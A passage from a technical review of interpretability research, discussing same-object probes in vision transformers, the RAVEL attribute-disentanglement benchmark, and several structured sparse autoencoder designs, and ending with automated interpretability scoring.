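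The same-object probe of Li and colleagues works on pairs of patches instead of lists of objects. It has to multiply the two activations, because adding them can't separate matching pairs from mixed ones. Suppose a linear probe scores patches of object A as $a$ and patches of object B as $b$. Two patches of A then add up to $2a$, two patches of B to $2b$, and a mixed pair to $a+b$, which is always halfway between them. No threshold can put both matching pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other. With multiplication, scores of $1$ for A and $-1$ for B give $1$ for both matching pairs and $-1$ for the mixed pair.

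In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was more accurate than both a linear probe and probes that first assigned each patch to a class or an object and then compared the results. Accuracy depended heavily on how the network was trained. The probe's best accuracy was 84.2% for a network trained on image labels and 82.9% for CLIP, but only 76.3% for the masked autoencoder MAE, not far above the 72.6% from always answering "different". The transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't produce a strong same-object signal.

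The signal also changes from layer to layer. Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, middle layers grouped the patches of each object, and late layers grouped all the red cars together. Someone who looked only at the last layer could mistake the class "red car" for a particular car.

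In another test, they placed four identical cars in one picture and subtracted one car's activations from those of each of the other three at matching patches. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, which they take as evidence of a compact code for identity. But the cars differ only in location. A network that added a smoothly varying position vector to every patch could produce the same clusters, so the test doesn't distinguish identity from location.

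The interventions are also hard to interpret. Replacing each patch's estimated binding vector with the average for its true object raised the score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 37.0%. But the averages relied on human-drawn outlines, so the edit gave the network part of the correct answer. The gain shows that information in this subspace can help with outlining, but not how much of it the unedited network stored there.

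### How the same-object signal fades

A network that represented object identity should link two patches of a bus as firmly when they lie at opposite ends as when they are side by side. The probe's confidence instead fades with distance, and in October 2026 Singal fitted a curve to the decline. For two patches of the same object at a distance of $d$ patches, the probability that the probe gives to "same" is close to

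$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The first term fades with distance at a rate set by $\lambda$, and $c$ is a floor. On COCO photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, with floors of 0.43 and 0.42. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probability of 0.5 favours neither answer. At these floors, the probe gives "different" a slightly higher probability than "same" for distant patches of the same object.

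The pattern held for three kinds of probe and for objects of different sizes, although the drop was larger for some probes than for others. In one measurement, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. It linked a part, such as a handle, to the rest of its object as readily as it linked two patches of the whole. The apparent benefit of occlusion disappeared when Singal compared objects of the same size.

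Some of the fading may come from how Singal trained the probe. Patches of the same object tend to be closer together than patches of different objects, and the training pairs weren't matched for distance. Activations contain position, so the probe could have learned to use distance to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. It wouldn't have needed distance if the identity signal were strong, so the fading is still a reason not to treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of object identity.

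Class is the other confounder. In the DINO models, the probe was less accurate on objects of the same class, and this gap barely changed when Singal compared pairs at the same distance. On COCO, the gap between same-class and different-class pairs was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches. The fading of the same-object signal with distance can't explain the gap, because the gap is largest where that signal is strongest.

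The definition of Huang and colleagues suggests a stricter standard for same-object probes. It counts location as a feature, and location is often the only feature that distinguishes two otherwise identical objects. A probe that met this standard would measure how much information the activations add about whether two patches share an object, beyond what each patch shows and where it is. Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal measures this. Matching the pairs of patches for distance and class during training, as well as in the final comparison, would be a step towards it.

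## Changing one attribute of an entity and leaving the rest

A network that binds properties to the right object might still be unable to keep those properties separate from each other. If an experimenter could make a language model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French, the edit would show the strongest kind of separation, in this case between facts the model learned in training. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests different methods on such edits.

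### Cause and isolation

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test an SAE on the country attribute, the experimenter runs the model on a question about Paris and on a sentence that mentions Tokyo. The SAE encodes the activation at the last token of each city's name. The experimenter then copies the latents chosen for "country" from Tokyo's code into Paris's code and decodes the result:

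$$\tilde h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \big(m_i\, z_i^{\text{Tokyo}} + (1-m_i)\, z_i^{\text{Paris}}\big)\, d_i$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 for the chosen latents and 0 for all others. The edited activation $\tilde h$ replaces the original one for Paris, and the model finishes its answer. The answer should now be "Japan" if the question was about the country, but still "French" if it was about the language.

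The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute to the other entity's value. The isolation score is the share of tests in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

Suppose that three methods each edit the country in ten pairs of cities, and that the other attributes are language and continent:

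| Method | Country changes | Language stays | Continent stays | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Method A turns Paris into something close to Tokyo, while method B barely edits it. Although their averages look passable, a score near 0.5 is not evidence that a method separates the attributes, because an edit that did nothing would have a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, which average 0.5.

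### Early results on Llama 2 and GPT-2

In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared several methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. PCA and the SAE learned their features without labels, and a linear classifier then picked the features that best predicted each attribute. An adversarial probe used labels to find the subspace whose removal made the attribute hardest to predict.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from the interventions themselves. If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, DAS edits the activation by

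$$\tilde h = (I - W^\top W)\,h^{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,h^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

and adjusts $W$ until the model answers "Japan". This replaces the part of the activation inside one subspace and keeps the rest. Multi-task DAS also trains $W$ to leave the answers about other attributes unchanged. A simpler method, masking, uses the same kind of training to select individual neurons.

The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types. The tests used either entities or prompt wordings that were absent from the training data.

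| Method | New entities | New prompts | Supervision when learning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | Expected answers after edits |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | Expected answers after edits |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 | Expected answers after edits |
| Masking | 52.2 | 49.8 | Expected answers after edits |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | Attribute labels |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | No labels |
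| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 | No labels |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | No labels |

The SAE did no better than an edit that changes nothing. Its latents for a city's language scored 91.8% for isolation but only 5.0% for cause, much like method B. Its latents for country had the opposite problem, scoring 70.0% for cause but only 40.4% for isolation.

The SAE's low score doesn't show that SAEs in general fail at this task. The researchers trained their own fairly small SAE, with 16,384 latents, on Wikipedia sentences. They also used a classifier to select latents that predicted an attribute, which may not be the ones that control the model's answer.

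Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the second problem by learning a mask over the latents from interventions. They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities and only two attributes, country and continent. These are the disentanglement scores for editing the country, in percent:

| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
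|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the model's output | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve later layers as well | 59 | 44 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 |

Only the OpenAI SAE performed about as well as the neurons, and no SAE came close to DAS. The neurons were themselves a weak baseline. In layer 1, the mask for country selected 89% of them, and swapping these changed the country in 96% of tests but preserved the continent in only 46%.

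Poor reconstruction explains some of the SAEs' losses. In layer 1, replacing the activation with the Bloom SAE's unedited reconstruction cut the model's accuracy on these cities to about half. The OpenAI SAE's reconstruction preserved 95%.

The DAS result suggests that GPT-2 represents country and continent in separate subspaces. But Chaudhary and Geiger split pairs of cities, not individual cities, between training and testing, so the same 40 cities could appear in both. In a 768-dimensional space, DAS may partly have learned to edit those particular cities.

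### SAEBench's version of the test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included an adapted version of RAVEL in *SAEBench*, a wider set of tests for SAEs. They tested three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). For each SAE, they trained a mask to select latents that changed the target attribute and left the others alone. This selection was supervised, although the SAE had learned its latents without supervision.

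They also left the reconstruction error out of the edited activation. Adding it back would have confined the edit to the chosen latents, but it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02, possibly because the error still contains information about the original city. The score therefore measures how well an experimenter can edit the SAE's reconstruction, which differs slightly from editing the full activation.

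Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. With dictionaries of 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores in the usual range of sparsity, and ReLU SAEs scored worst. Scores rose with the number of active latents, even above 400 per token, where most researchers would consider an SAE too dense to interpret easily. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent, as in the joint-atom calculation.

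Later measurements on Gemma-2-2B typically gave scores a little over 0.7. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with JumpReLU. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs trained from five random seeds averaged 0.717, with 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation. Jin and colleagues report that C2R, the penalty that reduced absorption, left the RAVEL score about the same, so absorption can evidently fall without latents becoming easier to edit in isolation.

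These scores are well above 0.5, so the latents allow some selective editing. It is less clear how much of this depends on what the SAE learned, because SAEs with frozen random atoms still scored 0.57 to 0.62 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. A supervised method that combined multi-task DAS with a learned mask scored 0.87 in SAEBench, though it trained for ten passes over the data instead of two.

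The average is also more reliable than its parts. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with different random seeds, the disentanglement score varied by about 0.001, but the cause score varied by 0.019. If two SAEs are each tested once, their cause scores need to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be meaningful.

SAEs did worse on another benchmark from 2025. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for locating the variables a model uses in tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS performed best, and SAE latents were no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions brought substantial further gains in a competition built on that benchmark.

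### Steering one concept at a time

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested whether changing a latent that responds to only one concept affects only that concept. They used artificial sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could control how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

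The latents looked well separated when judged by correlations. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several latents, and a probe typically needed about ten latents to reach its best accuracy.

The researchers then took the latent most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and restored the reconstruction error. Probes on the model's final layer measured the change in the log-odds of every label. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in label $j$ after steering the latent for label $i$, the selectivity of that latent is

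$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the labels of the other concepts. The researchers also calculated independence, which compares the effect of a label's own latent with the effects of the other concepts' latents on that label. Both ratios can exceed 1. These are the averages when the controlled correlation between labels was only 0.1:

| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
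|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between activations | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. These side effects are spread over seven to nine other labels, so the average one is about half the size of the intended effect. That is still far from changing one concept and leaving the rest alone. Some individual latents were much more selective than average.

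Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so the side effects did not come from interactions between latents. Suppose a past-tense latent raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while a positive-sentiment latent raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3. If steering both raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 4, the effects add perfectly, but the past-tense latent still changes sentiment.

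The test is harsher than RAVEL in two ways. RAVEL copies values that the latents take on another input, while setting a latent to five times its normal maximum may push the model into a state that no text would produce. Steering a single latent is also a crude way to edit a concept that is spread over ten latents. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text. But the experiment shows that a latent can affect several concepts even when its correlations look specific to one.

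### Being told the attribute

Supervised methods have an advantage on RAVEL because their training specifies which attribute to find. Multi-task DAS even trains on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Its score is best read as an estimate of how separable the attributes are for a method that is given them in advance. An SAE's training objective, by contrast, does not reward edits that change Paris's location but not its language.

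Labels alone don't guarantee separation either. In RAVEL, ordinary DAS found subspaces for city attributes that also changed the continent and time zone, and the multi-task version largely corrected this. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found a similar problem in image networks. When they learned a direction for each concept in photographs of celebrities, concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar directions. They added a penalty

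$$\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$$

where the rows of $C$ are the concept directions. The penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular and have length one. The directions became nearly perpendicular and still detected their concepts almost as well. In an image generator, the corrected direction could add a necktie without also adding a moustache.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that an SAE might reveal an attribute nobody has named, which DAS can't look for. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with known answers cover only a small part of what a model represents and examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. An SAE could therefore be useful for discovery even if it performs worse than DAS on countries and continents.

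This is a good reason to keep using SAEs, but it doesn't show that editing a latent changes only one attribute. An SAE's edits can be checked only on known attributes, and there the side effects are considerable. It would be surprising if edits to unknown attributes had much smaller side effects. SAEBench's procedure also needs a list of attributes before it can select which latents to edit. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance. It would be sensible to use an SAE to suggest an attribute, then collect examples of it and train a supervised method to test whether the model represents it separately.

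### Can country and language be separated at all?

The example of Paris in Japan is one of the hardest in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate.

Average scores can hide this difficulty. A city in RAVEL has six attributes, so the isolation score for country is an average over the other five. If every edit of the country also changed the language but left the other four attributes unchanged, isolation would still be 80%. Multi-task DAS scored 82.7% on new cities, but that score alone is little evidence of whether it can change a city's country without changing its language. SAEBench's supervised score of 0.87 has the same limitation. A method that never separated country from language but handled everything else perfectly would average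 about 0.92 over the two types of entity under RAVEL's definitions.

Correlated attributes can still be separable. If each country had exactly one language and no two countries shared a language, no data could distinguish a country feature from a language feature. But Toronto and Montreal are in the same country and have different main languages, and Montreal shares its main language with Paris, which is in another country. Mueller and colleagues note that even a few examples in which two concepts vary separately make it possible, in theory, to recover both.

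A particular model may or may not separate a city's country from its language. It might store the two separately in the activation for "Paris", or it might store only the country and work out the language from it in later layers. In the second case, changing the country would change the language too, however good the method, and the low isolation score would correctly describe the model. Five methods struggled with the same pairs, which points towards the model or the data as the cause, although all five look for neurons or linear subspaces and could miss a non-linear code.

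An intervention can sometimes change one attribute without changing another that logically depends on it. Japan is in Asia, so a consistent model that placed Paris in Japan would also place it in Asia, but RAVEL counts that change of continent as a failure of isolation. In GPT-2, DAS could change the country and keep the continent in more than 90% of tests, at least for the 40 cities it had trained on.

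Whether an edit leaves other attributes unchanged can also depend on the layer. In Llama 2, the isolation score for multi-task DAS on country rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of each name, so they could have missed information stored elsewhere. Cities like Montreal would allow a more direct test of whether the model derives language from country alone. If it does, copying the country subspace from Montreal to Paris should make it answer "English" for Paris, even though people in both cities mainly speak French.

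## Dictionaries with the separation built in

An ordinary SAE's training objective treats each activation separately, so it ignores the order of activations in a text and which pictures show the same galaxy at different angles. To make a dictionary separate certain properties, a designer has to add such information through, for example, a rule about neighbouring tokens, a rule about rotated images or a set of labels. Five methods from between November 2025 and September 2026 do this, and each depends on an assumption that may be false for a given network or dataset.

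### Topics that last and words that change

In a passage about photosynthesis, the topic stays the same for many tokens, while the part of speech changes with almost every word. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) base a training rule on this difference. They assign 20% of the latents to a "high-level" block and the rest to a "low-level" block, and train both with the nested reconstruction loss of a Matryoshka SAE, in which the high-level block comes first.

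A further loss applies only to the high-level block. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be this block's code for token $t$ of text $i$, let $s$ be cosine similarity, and let $N$ be the number of token pairs in a batch. One half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss falls when a token's code resembles its neighbour's and differs from the other codes in the batch, most of which come from other texts. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within each text and 0.1 between them gives a loss of 0.37. If all the codes were identical, the loss would be 0.69, so the block can't satisfy the rule by staying constant.

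On Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump in each active latent between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. This ratio averaged 0.10 in the high-level block of their SAE and 0.15 in the low-level block. In a Matryoshka SAE with blocks of the same sizes, the averages were 0.15 and 0.12. Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers also trained probes on exam questions to predict a token's subject area, the question it came from and its part of speech. The temporal SAE did better than the ordinary ones on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. However, the split between meaning and syntax is one-sided, because the high-level block contains more information about subject and question than the low-level block, but the probes predict part of speech equally well from both. Bhalla and colleagues attribute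 this to the Matryoshka loss, which rewards the high-level block for reconstructing whatever it can, including syntax. A latent in that block may therefore still encode grammar.

Stability is also an imperfect sign of meaning. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence in one token, and the layout of a table can last for hundreds. Location changes slowly too, so a latent for "near the start of the text" would have almost the same value on neighbouring tokens and would help to distinguish them from tokens at other positions in other texts. The probes didn't test for position, so the high-level block could contain such latents.

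An ablation on Pythia-160M suggests that the loss favours information about which text a token belongs to. When the researchers compared each token with a random one up to 24 places back, instead of with its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 10 points on part of speech and by 2 on subject.

### Why a fixed number of latents suits text badly

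In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) object to another assumption of ordinary SAEs, that the typical number of active features doesn't depend on how much text came before. Even BatchTopK, which lets the number vary, applies the same threshold to the fifth token as to the five-hundredth.

In two language models, the researchers estimated how many dimensions the activations occupied at each position in a text. The number grew steadily with position, whereas it stayed nearly flat in an artificial signal whose statistics didn't change over time. The preceding 500 activations could also account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. That many vectors would explain some of the variance by chance, but 500 random directions would cover only about a fifth of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B.

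Suppose a token near the start of a story contains five features, one near the end contains 40, and an SAE allows 20 active latents. On the later token, the SAE must either leave out half the features or combine some of them into joint atoms. Lubana and colleagues prove a geometric version of this limit. If activations near some point can vary in at least as many independent directions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for points that are close together. A gradual change in the story could then look like unrelated latents switching on and off.

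Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, gives each activation two codes that share one dictionary:

$$h_t \approx D\,(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}})$$

An attention step computes the predictable code $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ as a weighted average over earlier tokens. An SAE encoder then computes $z_t^{\text{new}}$ from what the predictable part leaves out, and only this second code has to be sparse. Suppose two earlier tokens have the codes $(2,0,0)$ and $(2,1,0)$ and receive equal weight. The predictable code is then $(2,0.5,0)$. If the current activation requires $(2,0.5,3)$, the new code is $(0,0,3)$, with one active latent instead of three. The current activation determines how much weight each earlier token receives, so the predictable code is not a pure forecast.

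To test the split, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations of Gemma-2-2B into slowly and quickly changing parts with equal energy. They then compared each part with the codes, using a similarity score (CKA) that runs from 0 to 1:

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

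The method reconstructed web text as accurately as a BatchTopK SAE. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens belonged to the same event. Ordinary SAE codes showed little of this structure.

The researchers also ran a small causal test, in which the model read a long random walk between words arranged in a graph and learned from the text alone which words could follow each other. They then replaced the last token's predictable representation with that of another word. For four of the nine words, the model's next-word predictions changed as the graph implied. Edits with the other codes never achieved this, but the method failed for the remaining five words, so it did not isolate everything the model uses.

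The predictable code isn't sparse, so an examiner can't read it as a short list of active latents. It also doesn't separate content from location. In chat transcripts, it arranged tokens both by speaker and by how far into the conversation they came, because a token's position is as predictable from context as its topic.

The new code also keeps the assumption of independence, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If a word introduces a topic that takes several sentences to develop, the new information in those sentences is related. Training on Llama models also caused problems, as the new code often dominated and made the predictable code useless until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a layer about four fifths of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part did not become dominant. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context as the model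 settles on its next token, so an ordinary SAE may suit those layers better.

### One atom for every rotation

A network may give a picture of a cup and the same picture turned by 90 degrees different activations. An ordinary SAE could then need four atoms for "cup", one for each quarter turn. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, use one atom and a learned rule for transforming it. They assume that turning the image by 90 degrees multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix $M$, whatever the image shows. After $p$ turns, the activation is

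$$h_p = M^p h_0 = \sum_i z_i\,(M^p d_i)$$

The latents $z_i$ stay the same and only the atoms change. If the atom for "cup" is $(1,0)$ and $M$ is a 90-degree rotation of the activation space, the four activations are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. One atom and one matrix replace four atoms, and every other feature can use the same matrix. STELLAR similarly divides its representation into one factor that stays constant when the image shifts and another that changes.

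Erdogan and Lucic train the SAE and the matrix separately. The matrix learns to predict the activations of rotated images from those of upright images. One version of the SAE receives a rotated image's activation and learns to reconstruct the upright image's activation. Two other versions reconstruct the upright image's activation from itself. One of these also penalises differences between the upright and rotated images' latents, and the other penalises differences between their reconstructions.

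The method depends on how well a single matrix can describe the effect of a rotation. The table compares the learned matrix with the simpler assumption that rotation changes nothing, using $R^2$, the share of variation explained:

| Network | Images | No change assumed | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Image transformer | Simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
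| Convolutional network for astronomy | Galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| Transformer for blood cells | Blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

The matrix is a large improvement for the small convolutional network. The image transformer's activations barely change when the shapes rotate, so the matrix has little to explain. One matrix is worse at capturing the effects of quarter turns of blood-cell images.

Probes trained on the equivariant SAEs' latents classified galaxies and blood cells more accurately than probes trained on the other SAEs' latents. On galaxies, they matched probes trained on the network's activations when given enough latents. The equivariant SAEs usually reconstructed these activations less accurately, which Erdogan and Lucic take as a warning against judging SAEs by reconstruction. The warning is reasonable, but the tasks favoured their method. A galaxy's type doesn't depend on its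 orientation, so a latent that doesn't vary with orientation loses no information needed to classify it.

The latents don't record the rotation, so reconstructing a rotated activation also requires the number of turns $p$. Researchers know $p$ when they have rotated the images themselves, but an ordinary photograph doesn't come with a value for it. An SAE that ignores rotation can also merge different contents. For example, it would give a 6 and a 9 the same latents, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

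The same idea could apply to location, with a matrix that moves every feature one patch to the right. But Erdogan and Lucic tested only rotations and flips, and their method requires a transformation that restores the original picture when repeated a fixed number of times. Shifts do this only if the picture wraps around at its edges.

### Slots for named concepts

The most direct way to get a latent for a concept is to reserve one and train it with labels. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *AlignSAE* for questions about people, such as "What is Alice's birth date?" They first trained GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, then trained an SAE with 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, called slots, for birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work.

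The SAE first learns to reconstruct activations without labels. A second stage then uses the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{slot}}),\,y\big) + \lambda_2\,\big\|\mathrm{corr}(z_{\text{slot}}, z_{\text{free}})\big\|_F^2 + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

The first term is the usual SAE loss. The cross-entropy term, CE, is low when the slot for the correct relation $y$ is much more active than the others. The correlation term discourages the free latents from carrying the same information as the slots. The last term trains a small extra network to predict the start of the answer from the value of the correct slot.

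In GPT-2's layer 6, the most active slot was the correct one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91.2% of questions with new wording. The researchers then added a multiple of another slot's atom to the activation, so that a question about a birth date might produce the name of the person's university. The model gave the right answer to the substituted question in 84.7% of cases, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 94.8%. Making the edit five times stronger reduced success to 23%. Unlike the edits in RAVEL, these change which fact the model reports without changing the fact itself.

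Removing parts of the objective shows that a slot can be easy to read without being useful for control, and the reverse. The swap scores are for the best edit strength in each version:

| Training objective | Correct slot, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Without slot labels | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Without the correlation penalty | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Without answer prediction | 17.2% | 72.0% |

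Guessing among six slots would be right 16.7% of the time. Without the correlation penalty, the slots usually identified the relation but hardly ever changed the answer. Without answer prediction, slot activity was almost useless for identifying the relation. Adding a slot's atom still often produced the intended answer, but only at 50 times the usual strength.

AlignSAE depends on someone having listed the right concepts. Concepts missing from the list go into the free latents, where ordinary splitting and fusion can still occur. The main evidence comes from a small model and template questions with one clear relation each. Assigning slots to such relations is much easier than assigning them to vague or overlapping concepts.

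### Learning from two piles of pictures

Labelling whole datasets takes less work than labelling each concept. Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with a background set, such as faces without glasses, and a target set, such as faces with glasses. They want a "common" factor for what the sets share and a "salient" factor for what only the target set contains. SAGE is not a sparse dictionary, because each factor is a full grid of patch vectors. It splits the output $z$ of a frozen DINOv3 encoder into

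$$z \approx z_{\text{common}} + z_{\text{salient}}$$

and a frozen decoder turns the sum, or either factor alone, back into a picture.

The dataset labels don't determine this split, because a model could reconstruct every image perfectly by putting everything into the common factor and leaving the salient factor empty. Liang and colleagues therefore add losses that reward successful swaps. Removing the salient factor from a target image should make it look like a background image, and adding that factor to a background image should make it look like a target. Two additional networks evaluate the results. A sparsity penalty keeps shared content out of the salient factor, and further losses require that both factors can be recovered from the swapped image.

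In the main test, the background set contained ImageNet photographs, and the target set contained photographs with a handwritten digit on top. SAGE never received the identity of the digit, but a linear probe identified it from the salient factor with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 32.8% from the original DINOv3 representation. Probes trained to identify the category of the photograph reached 76.5% accuracy from the common factor and only 4.5% from the salient factor, so little information about the scene had leaked into the salient factor. Pictures decoded from the common factor alone no longer showed the digit.

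In ablations, removing the swap loss lowered the accuracy of predicting the digit from the salient factor to 12.3%, close to chance. Removing the sparsity penalty on target images raised the accuracy of predicting the category from the salient factor to 30.2%.

This is good evidence that SAGE separates two kinds of content, but SAGE doesn't separate content from location. When the researchers moved a salient factor to another photograph, the digit 7 appeared with the same stroke shape and in the same place. To generate new images of the same digit in other scenes, they had to discard location by taking each channel's maximum over all patches.

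SAGE also assumes that the two sets differ only in the property of interest. If the people with glasses were older on average, the salient factor could also encode signs of age. This risk is more serious in medicine. On retinal scans, a probe trained on the salient factor could distinguish three diseases with 96.0% accuracy, although SAGE's training had used only the labels "normal" and "disease". But if the healthy and diseased scans came from different machines, the factor could also encode differences between the machines.

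### When the structure is a finding

The more structure a designer builds into a dictionary, the less we learn about the network by finding that structure there. A temporal SAE's high-level latents are stable because the loss rewards stability. Their better performance on subject areas is more informative, because the training used no subject labels. Yang and colleagues state that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from their supervised objective and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the relations.

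SAGE's digit result has the same limit. SAGE computes the salient factor from the DINOv3 representation, so that representation must already have contained the digit information, even though a linear probe could recover little of it. SAGE's trained encoder made that information easier to read. The 95.0% accuracy therefore describes the encoder's output, not how DINOv3 stores digits.

An imposed structure can still be informative if the network could have failed to support it. Yang and colleagues used the same labels and objective at every layer of GPT-2, so the labels alone can't explain why the correct slot was the most active for only 23.8% of test questions at layer 0 but 100% at layer 6. Similarly, nothing guaranteed that one matrix would predict the effect of rotation in the small convolutional network as well as it did.

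Results that weren't part of the training objective are also stronger evidence, though sometimes about the data instead of the network. SAGE grouped together some faces that the dataset wrongly listed as wearing glasses. A manual check of 3,437 images found 39 faces without glasses, and 34 of them were in that group. The temporal SAE helped Bhalla and colleagues notice that, in a safety dataset, the answers human raters rejected averaged 49 tokens, while those they chose averaged 38.

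A useful control for AlignSAE would be to train slots for arbitrary concepts, such as "birth city or employer". If those slots were as easy to read and as effective in swaps as the "birth city" slot, that slot's success would be little evidence that GPT-2 represents birth city as a separate concept.

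## How the interpretability of features is measured

Researchers usually measure how interpretable a latent is by having a language model describe it, then checking whether the description predicts when the latent is active. A high score shows that the description fits most of the activity tested. It doesn't show that the latent responds to every instance of the concept, that it affects the network's output, or that the network uses the concept.

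### Describing a latent and testing the description

The standard procedure is called automated interpretability. Researchers run a large collection of text through the network and gather passages that activate a given latent, often those that activate it most. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "terms for measurements". A language model acting as the judge then reads the description and new passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

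In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, the explainer received up to 15 top passages for each latent. The judge received 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random ones that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Researchers repeat this for a sample of latents and average the scores.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) combines three versions of the test. For the detection score, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. For the fuzzing score, the judge receives activating passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activated the latent. The embedding score, which needs no judge, measures whether activating passages are closer in meaning to the description than random passages are. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the description captures the topic but not the particular words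 that activate the latent.

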